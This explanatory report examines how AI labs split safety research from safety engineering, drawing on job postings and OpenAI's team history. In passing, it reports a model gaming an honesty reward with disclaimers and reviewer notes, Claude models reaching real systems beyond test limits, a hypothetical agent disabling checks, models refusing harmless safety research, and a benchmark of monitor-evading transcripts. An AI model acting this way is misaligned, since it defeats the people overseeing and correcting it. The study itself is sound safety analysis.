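# How the division between safety engineering and safety research affects which AI risks get attention

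## What separates safety research from safety engineering

AI safety work aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to do it, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Safety researchers run experiments to study how models fail, propose ways to prevent those failures, and write up the results. Safety engineers build and run safeguards for models in use, such as filters, monitoring and emergency procedures. A danger could go unaddressed if researchers know of it but only engineers can act on it, or if engineers see something odd that only a researcher would recognise as dangerous.

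### Safety work over the life of a model

A large language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. Safety work starts during this training. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the Safeguards team discusses with the training teams which behaviours the model should and should not show, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. The company also looks for signs that a model is learning to collect rewards without doing the task. In February 2026 its staff noticed a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding disclaimer after disclaimer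 to win a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Evaluation comes next, and consists of structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's testers check whether Claude follows the company's usage policy in clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations, and they measure how much it could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. The results can lead a company to build new safeguards. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that the tool could help spammers, so the company built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model Astra can find and exploit unknown security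 flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, that finding required the company to strengthen the model's safeguards.

Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains hard. Some appear when the developer's own staff start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Such internal use counts as deployment because the model is doing real work with real access.

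After public release, the work focuses on traffic. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that recognise particular violations as they happen. When a classifier detects a violation, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or warn or ban the account. Analysts also search for abuse that shows only in aggregate, such as an influence operation spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic uses what they learn to change the standing instructions of the model already in use, or the scoring that will shape it in further training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's similar work into three stages. OpenAI contains models in sealed computing environments during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale once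 outsiders have access. Misuse is a person using the model to cause harm, and misalignment is the model acting against what its developers or users intend without anyone having asked it to.

### Findings and running systems

The main product of a piece of work is a better guide than its stage to whether it is research or engineering, because every stage needs both. Safety research mainly produces findings or methods about how AI systems can fail or how people can make them safe. Safety engineering mainly produces running systems or procedures that prevent, detect or stop harm from AI.

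People judge safety research and safety engineering by different standards. A research finding has to be true and new, and it has to hold beyond the model in the experiment, while a system has to work well in use. Anthropic writes that its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments) while keeping down both computing cost and the blocking of harmless content, but a paper can succeed without meeting any of these requirements.

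SLEIGHT-Bench, a benchmark listed among the 2026 articles on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, collects evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors, the automated systems that read a model's activity and flag trouble. As research, the project succeeds once it demonstrates the blind spots. An engineer who runs a monitor still needs a fix. It has to catch the evasions without overwhelming human reviewers with false alarms, cost no more than the company will pay, and keep working after the next model arrives. Work can meet one of these standards and completely fail the other. A crude keyword filter might prevent a good deal of harm without teaching anyone anything, while an elegant result about a contrived setting might be of no use to the people on call.

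A single event can call for both kinds of work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic attributed this to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models may have reasoned their way past evidence that they had reached the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The engineering response was stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. The research response was to replay the episodes with targeted changes and inspect the models' internal states, to learn what the models had taken to be real. Isolation can work even if nobody knows this, but training the behaviour away requires knowing it.

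### Titles, functions and disciplines

People who speak of a split between research and engineering in AI safety may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The distinction may refer to job titles such as research scientist, research engineer and software engineer. Employers use these titles loosely, as their job postings show, and a title does not determine what its holder produces. During 2026, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated researchers from model training into safeguards and security, presumably giving few of them new titles.

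People who distinguish safety research from safety engineering may mean a difference in what teams have to deliver. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it gave the team topics such as monitoring techniques and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). A broader Safeguards organisation remained responsible for building deployment infrastructure, implementing safety mechanisms and maintaining user policies. This division did not follow job titles, since the research team was recruiting both scientists and engineers.

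Or they may mean the distance between the AI safety field as a whole and systems safety engineering, the older discipline from aviation, nuclear power and defence that analyses hazards in a whole system of machines, people and procedures. Its practitioners hold that safety is a property of the system, never of a single component, and that serious accidents come from interactions among parts that each looked acceptable. They therefore have independent reviewers challenge the designers, give as much care to a system in service as to its design, and write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An engineer who builds classifiers at an AI company is doing safety engineering by the definition above but may never have carried out a hazard analysis, so a laboratory could employ hundreds of safety engineers and no systems safety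 engineers.

### Is AI safety a kind of safety engineering?

To a systems safety engineer, AI developers' usual practice looks incomplete. Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) provide evidence, but they do not determine who may halt a deployment, what evidence a release requires or how much uncertainty is tolerable. Many of the failures also look familiar to the engineer. A language model that exploits loopholes in its test, for example, resembles a robot that follows its instructions literally and ends up somewhere dangerous. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), objects to the phrase "AI safety" because, he argues, it treats the technology as a system when it is a component of one.

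The stock example comes from aviation. The factors behind Boeing's accidents included a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest between the company and the authorities, and Boeing's undue influence over its own oversight, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Roel Dobbe's work on system safety and AI. Testing the software would not reveal any of these. The institute adds that most work on AI safety, ethics and policy has yet to interpret safety in this systemic way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by two specialists in assuring critical systems who describe themselves as outsiders to AI, makes the more general point that assurance can fail because it addresses the wrong risks, regardless of whether its techniques are good or it communicates its claims well.

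In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety is broader than safety engineering. They accept that much technical work fits within safety engineering, since studying how a trained system goes wrong is a form of hazard analysis. But they say that defining the field by engineering methods would exclude work that nearly everyone considers central, such as theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, or proposals to license large models. It would also neglect harms from autonomous AI, "for which no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering". They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever its method and however large or small the harm, and they conclude that laboratories should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

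This seems right as a point about definitions. The further argument, that an engineering-only field would prevent less harm, is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare that field with one that ranks projects solely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and no restricted field could do better by that measure. Real organisations cannot directly determine how much harm to expect each project to prevent, so they need rules of thumb, and "analyse the hazards of the whole system first" might be a good one. Most of what systems safety engineers ask for is also compatible with the paper, which disputes a definition but not the milder view that AI developers should borrow lessons from engineering.

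The harder dispute is whether the lessons of safety engineering transfer to AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that adopting the best practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and called their wholesale rejection one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise smart people had made. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who once worked at a firm that built parts for a solar probe, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Byrnes explains that high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters. They model how everything from component tolerances to overall performance fits together, then compare test measurements with those models to find what the models left out. Byrnes argues that these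 methods don't carry over directly to an AI that founds and runs a company, because nobody can write a specification for a system whose value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. Yet Byrnes also thinks something equally rigorous is the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and doubts that any AI company is equipped to do it.

Commenters on the post disagreed. One cited the methods of Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety, in which engineers specify the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, a much shorter list than everything the system should do. Another proposed very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of attack. Byrnes answered that a car can be nearly perfect on a dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain. The disagreement depends largely on how much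 the conditions of use will differ from the conditions of testing. Byrnes's argument is stronger for an AI that runs companies on its own for years, but the case for borrowing engineering methods is strong for models whose activity people can still log, read and interrupt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes a position between the two. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new complexity at each level of capability makes the rigour of aviation hard to match.

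### The researcher who builds the classifier

To test the definitions by product on an awkward case, suppose a research scientist devises a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons, publishes the method, and then keeps working on the classifier until it filters live traffic. Is she a researcher or an engineer?

Something similar happened at Anthropic, where researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The Safeguards Research Team followed, and Anthropic said it placed the team beside the builders partly so that its members would gain experience putting safety techniques into production. Anthropic's report on its stricter ASL-3 protections draws on red-teaming of earlier versions of the classifiers and on tests of the versions Anthropic was about to release. Even a group clearly focused on research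 can also do engineering. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop methods and datasets, and also try to implement the assistant persona they study.

The definitions apply to pieces of work, so the scientist can be doing research in March and engineering in June. Asking what would count as failure can help tell them apart. While she is developing the method, she has failed if the reported result is wrong. Once the classifier is live, she has failed if it goes down, lets the dangerous request through, or blocks a chemistry teacher. Testing a release candidate is harder to classify. It produces a finding, but only about one system and for one decision, so it probably belongs with engineering. Some tasks will be ambiguous under any definition.

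In a hand-off, the team that produced a finding, warning or tool passes it to the team that must use it. Her case avoids a hand-off because she takes the classifier from research into use herself, so nobody else has to be persuaded to take it over. If she had moved to a new project on publication, someone else would have needed the time, the knowledge and the instruction to do so.

### The argument in four premises

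The suspicion that this division decides which risks get attention amounts to an argument:

1. Laboratories and safety institutes divide safety work between research roles and engineering roles.
2. Organisations act mainly on risks that are somebody's job.
3. Some risks fall between the roles.
4. The division, and not something else, causes the neglect of those risks.

Changing who owns which risks would change which ones get attention. Owning a risk here means having the duty to watch it and the information, resources and authority to act on it.

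In a hypothetical case, a coding agent passes every test before release, but some weeks into work on a customer's software, it begins to switch off checks that slow it down. The researchers who study such behaviour are busy testing the next model. The engineers who run the monitoring built it to catch malicious users, and this user is not malicious. Both groups are doing their jobs well. According to the argument, the agent's behaviour goes unattended because it is part of neither group's job, and it would get attention if someone made it part of one.

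The inference depends on what "division" means. Different job titles would be unlikely to cause neglect in a laboratory where everyone did both kinds of work, so premise 1 must be about a division of functions. If the problem were instead a lack of systems safety engineering, the remedy might be to hire or train people in that discipline, and reassigning risks among existing staff might not solve it.

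The argument depends most on premise 4, because the first three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. The agent's behaviour might go unaddressed because nobody knows how to detect it reliably, because a fix would delay a product, or because it is too new for anyone to have planned for it. In any of these cases, an organisation could make someone responsible for the behaviour and see little change.

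## How the jobs were divided, and what job postings now ask for

The first premise, that employers divide safety work between research and engineering, is easiest to test by looking at individual jobs, because employers publicly describe the people they want to hire. The best-known division, between research scientists and research engineers, is mostly within research and has been fading since about 2021. It is weak evidence about the split between people who produce findings and people who run systems. Job postings from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence.

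### Scientists, engineers and members of technical staff

DeepMind, the London laboratory that became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, long had two career ladders for technical staff. Research scientists usually had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and the company generally expected them to lead projects. Research engineers needed strong programming skills and a working knowledge of machine learning. The safety teams also hired scientists and engineers separately. In May 2022 DeepMind was advertising positions for both on its Alignment Team, which studied how to avoid AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes.

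Even at DeepMind, job titles were a poor guide to who did what. *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, a DeepMind posting online in April 2024, listed proposing algorithms, designing experiments and analysing results as everyday work for an engineer. Staff and outsiders disagreed publicly about how much the career ladder for engineers held people back. Some knew engineers who had found it hard to lead projects, while a member of the safety group could name two engineers who were leading them.

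OpenAI and Anthropic gave scientists and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", but both kept the older titles in their job postings. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote in *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021) that Anthropic advertised for a "research engineer" or "infrastructure engineer" because the people it liked tended to call themselves that.

Jones was mainly trying to recruit. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and safety researchers who had mostly made predictions about future systems could now run experiments on a real one. The experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, and few people in the field had learned to handle projects of that size. Jones therefore thought a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work. As a test, he asked readers whether they could add a feature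 to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work.

Jones also described organisations in which researchers make prototypes and "toss them over the wall" for engineers to clean up, which he thought put engineers off. Engineers who expected this applied for research jobs instead, where employers judged them on measures that didn't suit them. Jones wrote that Anthropic made no hard distinction between engineers and researchers. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs call one another.

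Jones wanted engineers to build the infrastructure for experiments, so their work still produced findings. The division that Jones saw disappearing was between two groups who both did research. Anthropic did not release a public product until 2023, so in 2021 it had no customer traffic to filter.

The division between research and engineering jobs has continued to weaken. In a 2026 job posting, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, Google DeepMind still advertises for a research engineer but tells applicants that everyone on the team is "better thought of as members of technical staff" and expects them all to be strong in both research and engineering.

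### The argument that the roles have merged

In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) claims more generally that large models have removed the divide between research and engineering. He places research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers on one spectrum, from inventing methods to putting them into products. His evidence is job descriptions, careers pages and accounts of hiring at six large companies.

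The technical part of the argument is convincing. Training a large model means splitting the work over many machines, which have to keep exchanging results. If the exchange is too slow, the solution might be a better network algorithm or a change to the learning method so that the machines exchange results less often. Choosing between them takes someone who understands both. Anthropic reports that all its papers have engineers as co-authors, and Amazon expects its applied scientists to write the production code for their algorithms.

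But Piskala's comparison of the four roles shows that people with overlapping skills are still expected to produce different things. Publications are a research scientist's primary output, while machine learning engineers rarely publish. Getting a model into a product is a primary goal for machine learning engineers and applied scientists, but people in the two research roles only support that work. Piskala also acknowledges that companies may judge researchers on papers or patents and engineers on reliability and code quality. Someone who could do either kind of work will probably do the kind her employer rewards.

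Piskala acknowledges that public documents can be "aspirational", that his claims cover only 2024 and 2025, and that he did not measure whether organisations with blended roles do better. He also writes about AI jobs in general and says little about safety teams. These limits matter most for his remark that overlapping skills leave no "gaps" between an idea and a reliable deployed system. If that were true of safety work, it would be strong evidence against the third premise, that some risks fall between the roles, but he did not test it.

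MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety and helps them find jobs, heard a different account in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reports that safety research and production implementation are "distinct roles" at the companies building the most capable models. Researchers explore and test ideas, and implementers turn those ideas into production systems.

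The interviews also suggest why the split persists. An implementer has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, people outside these companies cannot study this work, and it requires skills that engineers usually learn over years in industry. The companies therefore fill implementation jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the internal systems. A newcomer from a safety fellowship has a better chance of getting a research job.

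John Teichman alone conducted the interviews and wrote the report, which MATS Research describes as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He does not say how many interviewees worked at frontier companies. Still, hiring managers know things about the work that a careers page leaves out, so I would give their account of whether the same people do both research and implementation more weight than Piskala's documents.

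The two accounts can be reconciled. Piskala is mostly right that scientists and engineers now share the work of building and studying models, while the MATS interviews concern a later boundary, where a safety idea becomes part of a product. In April 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for a new team that works at that boundary. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, the job posting, describes a plan for about three researchers for every software engineer. The team tests new protections on stored data and small portions of live traffic, then decides whether to hand an idea to a production team or drop it. Including this hand-off in the job description suggests that the boundary still exists.

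### Six postings compared

Five Anthropic postings and one from the UK AI Security Institute show how employers describe the work on each side. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job involves running experiments on how powerful models might go wrong and how to steer them. The other four Anthropic jobs are in its Safeguards organisation: *Software Engineer, Safeguards*; *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025); *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards*; and *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026). The institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting, which had a deadline of 31 March 2026, is for a team that tests models for misalignment.

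Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while holding other aims. Research sabotage means a model deliberately spoiling research it has been given to do, and self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

| Job | Duties | Risks named | Product expected | Qualifications | Production systems |
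|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Experiment on oversight and control; build deliberately misaligned models to study; assess models before release | Risks from "powerful future systems", alignment failures, jailbreaks | Papers, blog posts, assessments, experiments that inform company policy | Significant software or machine learning experience; some empirical AI research | None mentioned; experience of complex shared code is a plus |
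| Anthropic, Safeguards software | Build monitoring and abuse detection; analyse user reports | Disallowed use, "unwanted model behaviors", harm to users' well-being | Detection and enforcement systems, dashboards for analysts | 5–10 or more years of software engineering, preferably on spam, fraud or abuse | Real-time defences that work at scale |
| Anthropic, Safeguards machine learning and research | Train classifiers; trace harms across many exchanges; research automated red-teaming | Coordinated cyberattacks, influence operations, prompt injection, other risks from agents, harm to users' well-being | Classifiers, monitoring systems, defences against attacks on agents | 4 or more years in machine learning or applied research; worry about misuse | Work runs from first experiments to production |
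| Anthropic, applied safety research | Study how to make evaluations realistic and their grading accurate | Misuse, prompt injection, harm to users' well-being | Evaluation pipelines that run in training, at launch and afterwards | 4 or more years of software or machine learning engineering | Production-quality pipelines |
| Anthropic, red team | Attack the company's products as a criminal would; automate the attacks | Account manipulation, payment fraud, abuse of product features, "emergent risks" from advanced capabilities | Findings for product teams, automated test frameworks | Security testing; jailbreaking; a public record of flaws found | Tests deployed products |
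| AI Security Institute, alignment red team | Search for misalignment; evaluate models before and after release | Loss of control, including deceptive alignment, research sabotage and self-exfiltration | Reports to companies and governments, papers, evaluation software | A substantial research project on frontier models; strong engineering | None mentioned |

Job titles are used loosely, as the history would suggest. A "research engineer" may write papers on deceptive models or train filters for live traffic, and Anthropic offers the same salary range for both jobs, $350,000 to $500,000. The institute uses one posting for engineers and scientists and wants applicants who have written more than research code.

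The jobs differ more clearly in what they produce and which risks they address, and these two differences go together. Staff who work on loss of control and alignment failures mainly produce papers, reports and assessments. Staff who build running systems work on misuse, prompt injection, fraud and user well-being. Applied safety research produces both methods and working pipelines, but the risks named for it are the ones Safeguards works on.

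Safety research jobs also seem to focus on later risks than safety engineering jobs do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) asks researchers to focus on "powerful future systems", such as models that would need the company's ASL-3 or ASL-4 protections. Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but a June 2026 copy of the posting still has this wording, probably because nobody had updated it. OpenAI makes the distinction more deliberately in *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, which describes a team that is to understand misalignment risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm".

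Findings can still pass between safety research and safety engineering. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that, while testing Claude models for research sabotage, it found that they sometimes refused to help with harmless safety research. Anthropic then tested for the problem and fixed it in its next release.

### Risks that the six postings leave out

None of the six employees would clearly be responsible for watching a model in ordinary use for misbehaviour that no user had asked for, and acting on it. The Safeguards software job comes close, since Anthropic's summary mentions "unwanted model behaviors", but the listed duties refer to detecting behaviour by "API partners", the businesses that build on Claude. The Safeguards machine learning job includes anomalous behaviour and risks from agents, but Anthropic introduces the role as detecting and mitigating misuse. The institute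 evaluates models after release, but as an outside tester.

The jobs leave out other risks too. No job in the set includes keeping a model contained during testing, or studying harm that arises between several AI agents. Use of models by a developer's own staff appears only as an example, when the institute mentions AI research assistants at laboratories among the things its staff might analyse. Neither employer asks for experience in systems safety engineering.

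It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody was hiring for this work. Three other postings from 2026 come much closer to the missing job:

- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, online in June, is for someone who both studies oversight and deploys it. The duties include monitoring agents' actions and searching deployment data for model failures and "oversight gaps". OpenAI names overeagerness, covert actions and avoidance of restrictions among the failures to test for.
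- OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations*, online in September, is for a team that aims to prevent "severe unintended outcomes" from agents and uses real-world failures in training. The person hired would work with the engineers of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and measure how many harmful actions the controls miss.
- Anthropic's *Research Engineer, AI Observability*, also online in June, covers monitoring of both training and deployment, and both misuse and misalignment. But the person hired would build tools for other researchers and investigators, who would presumably do most of the watching.

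So the omission is partly due to which six jobs were compared. By mid-2026, both companies were advertising jobs that combined work on misalignment with work on deployed systems.

The same caution applies to on-call duty, which none of the six mentions but Anthropic's infrastructure jobs do include. In the *Staff+ Site Reliability Engineer, Safeguards ML Infra* job, from August 2026, the engineer takes on-call shifts, checks that the right safeguards are running on each new model, and can reverse a faulty change. The job does not require familiarity with machine learning research. Another on-call role at Anthropic, *Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards*, involves closing a "visibility gap" between the models Anthropic serves itself and those that customers reach through other companies' clouds. An engineer who gets an alert at night may therefore know a lot about servers but very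 little about deceptive alignment. That engineer could handle an outage but would need a colleague with other training to assess a strange transcript.

Misuse jobs can be much more specific. Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 Anthropic openings in July 2026 aimed at preventing misuse, including jobs for specialists in chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. A spokesperson said the titles name the exact harm so that the right experts apply. Some of this difference may reflect how well people understand the risks, since it is easier to name a job after nuclear weapons than after a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

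### What a posting cannot show

Inferring an organisation's structure from its job postings is risky because they describe only vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, warn that a team with twenty openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. One advertisement might lead to ten hires or to none. In their data from early March 2026, research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Those figures count vacancies in all kinds of research, so they don't show how many people at either company work on safety.

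Job postings probably undercount engineering jobs more than research jobs. If companies fill implementation jobs mostly from within, as the MATS interviews suggest, many of those jobs are never advertised. Someone who read only Anthropic's postings would see almost no sign that it reassigned product engineers during 2026.

Authority is even harder to judge from the postings. Anthropic's posting for a Safeguards reliability engineer is unusual because it explicitly gives the engineer the power to reverse a change. That power covers how safeguards are deployed, which is much narrower than the power to stop a model's release. The other postings mostly use verbs like "inform", "surface" and "collaborate". The same wording could describe work with a research team that acts on reported abuse patterns that afternoon or one that has other priorities until the next model.

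What staff do can also differ from their job descriptions. Anthropic wants alignment researchers who "pick up slack" outside their own role, and it wants its reliability engineer to close gaps "where nobody has yet raised their hand". I would not read much into either phrase, since growing companies often use this language when recruiting. But if staff do work this way, they may be covering risks that aren't in any job posting, and those risks would stay covered only as long as someone volunteered.

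### Choosing a team by the risk

The link between the kind of risk and the kind of work also affects who applies. In mid-2025, the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team posted a recruiting notice on a forum whose readers tend to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He wrote that the team focused on "present day and near future harms" and needed machine learning experts, with or without safety experience.

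One reader replied that most people able to do this job could do something better, such as work on misalignment. The reader considered misuse through a company's own service a smaller danger and closer to being solved. The reader added that Safeguards at Anthropic would do nothing about stolen models or models that anyone can download, while alignment research might help several companies. The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment was very important, but said that Anthropic's example could raise standards at other companies, as it had influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind.

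Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the politics, might carry over to misalignment. The commenter thought someone who deliberately aimed for this could reasonably expect to do as much good as someone doing fairly thoughtful work on the alignment science team. The commenter still advised people worried about misalignment to prefer alignment science by default.

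Anthropic's job postings fit the same pattern as the comments, which are too few to show where people went. The company looks for classifier builders who "are worried about misuse risks", and for alignment researchers with some familiarity with technical safety research. If applicants follow these cues, and if companies also move engineers over from product teams, the staff closest to live traffic will include fewer people who came to the field because of misalignment. This sorting by interest could happen even in a company where everyone had the same title and similar skills.

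The division may be weakening. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2026 that he generally favoured working on company safety teams and expected demand for software engineering to grow relative to machine learning research. Someone whose main worry is misalignment can now apply to build monitoring for agents at OpenAI, an option that hardly came up in the 2025 discussion.

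## How laboratories and institutes divided safety among teams

Teams are better evidence for the first premise than job postings because a team usually keeps its duties when people leave, and companies tend to announce what a new team is for.

OpenAI has left the fullest public record, mostly because it has reorganised so often and so many of its former staff have talked about it. In 2023 the company divided safety work by how far off the danger was, but by 2026 it divided much of that work by type of harm. It also separated research from engineering, mainly inside larger groups that did both.

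### Three teams and three time frames

Dave Willner headed OpenAI's trust and safety division until he stepped down in July 2023. The Information later reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams (*OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, 2023). OpenAI had already announced one of them, Superalignment, in July. Its purpose was to make sure that people could control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined (Fortune, 2024).

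Safety Systems covered models already in use. Preparedness covered the most powerful models during development and release, so its time frame fell between those of the other two teams, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) explained. OpenAI also described risk in these terms. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023), the head of Preparedness, told a US Senate forum that the company wanted to consider near-term and longer-term dangers together. An OpenAI post on preparedness from around the same time placed risks on a spectrum from existing systems to superintelligence.

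The Decoder and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* also described the three teams. Together with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), they give a fairly complete account of each team's job.

| Team | Models covered | Risks named | Main work | People, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Models already in use | Misuse, loss of privacy, false information | Reducing harm from deployed models | Roughly 15–20 |
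| Preparedness | The most powerful models, during development and release | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy; dangers not yet identified | Research, evaluations, monitoring, forecasting | 4, with plans for 15–20 |
| Superalignment | Future systems that exceed human abilities | Failure to control such systems | Methods for aligning and controlling them | Roughly 15–20 |

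Preparedness was to test powerful models in each of its four categories and score them low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Each month it would report to OpenAI's leadership, the board and a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The advisory group would recommend what to do, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and would keep developing only those that scored high or lower.

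OpenAI described a hypothetical case in which its Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. The team projects that a model still in training will reach the critical risk level for cyberattacks within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree with the projection, so OpenAI must protect the model against theft and may not continue training it until safeguards lower its risk score. Discovering the prompting technique is research, while keeping the scorecard and triggering the urgent review are engineering. Preparedness did both, so it does not fit neatly into a division between the two.

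Preparedness was to measure dangers and hand off most of the work of reducing them to other teams. It would gather recommendations from Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research, and Security would put protections against theft in place.

Dividing safety work by when the risks would arise also separated research from operations to some extent, without OpenAI having to separate researchers from engineers. Nobody can run a filter on a system that does not exist yet, so a team responsible for superintelligence will mostly do research, while a team responsible for current users will mostly operate safeguards. The job postings of 2025 and 2026 show a similar link between later risks and research.

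There was a reasonable case for the arrangement. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, approved of treating current models, new frontier models and superintelligence as different problems, because what works on an earlier problem probably won't work on a later one. But over time, a danger that starts with Superalignment, the team concerned with the distant future, can turn up in a product, and the framework has no step for passing it on. OpenAI did plan some contact between the teams. In a passage thezvi quotes, the company wrote that Preparedness would track real-world misuse with teams like Safety Systems, and "emergent misalignment risks" with Superalignment.

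### What the 2023 scheme left out

OpenAI's plan did not clearly assign misalignment in models already in use to either team. The Superalignment team specialised in misalignment but worked on future systems. The Safety Systems team handled current models, but the monitoring of live use that OpenAI described was for misuse.

The framework came closest to addressing the problem in its rules for the critical level. Before going further with such a model, OpenAI would need dependable evidence that the model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. A sample scorecard also included a test for reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the task. Both measures covered models under test, but the framework did not assign anyone at OpenAI to look for the same behaviour in customers' ordinary work.

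The limit on deployment did not cover models used only by OpenAI's own staff, because a footnote defined deployment as the range of ways of "releasing a technology for external impact". The limit on further development did cover them, but it applied at a higher level of danger. A model that scored high could therefore be too dangerous to release and still be available inside the company.

Preparedness also had to look for catastrophic risks outside its existing categories, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns", and argue for their inclusion. This suggests OpenAI had considered that some risks might not belong to any team. But in December 2023 Preparedness consisted of only Mądry and three colleagues, who also had to design the tests for the risks already in its categories.

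### Closures between 2024 and early 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had at the time, but about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received this. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, August 2024).

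The Superalignment team's work was less about the distant future than its name suggests. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the team was supposed to develop approaches for systems that manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed". OpenAI had therefore assigned research on one important kind of deployment-time misalignment to the team with the most distant time frame. That was defensible while such systems were hypothetical, but it meant that closing the team affected work on this problem as well as plans for superintelligence.

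Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, rather than describing a purge. His numbers are rough and he gave them after leaving, but they cover safety staff generally, which suggests that the loss went beyond one team's reorganisation.

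In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, and the company closed the team he had led, AGI Readiness, which worked on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports testimony from Campbell, a former employee, that OpenAI let the team's staff look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none offering the work she wanted to do, and left. (Campbell's account puts the end of Superalignment at about the same time, which conflicts with reports from May.) A company that moves a team's members elsewhere can truthfully say it has kept the people, but their work on the subject will continue only if the new teams have a reason to do it.

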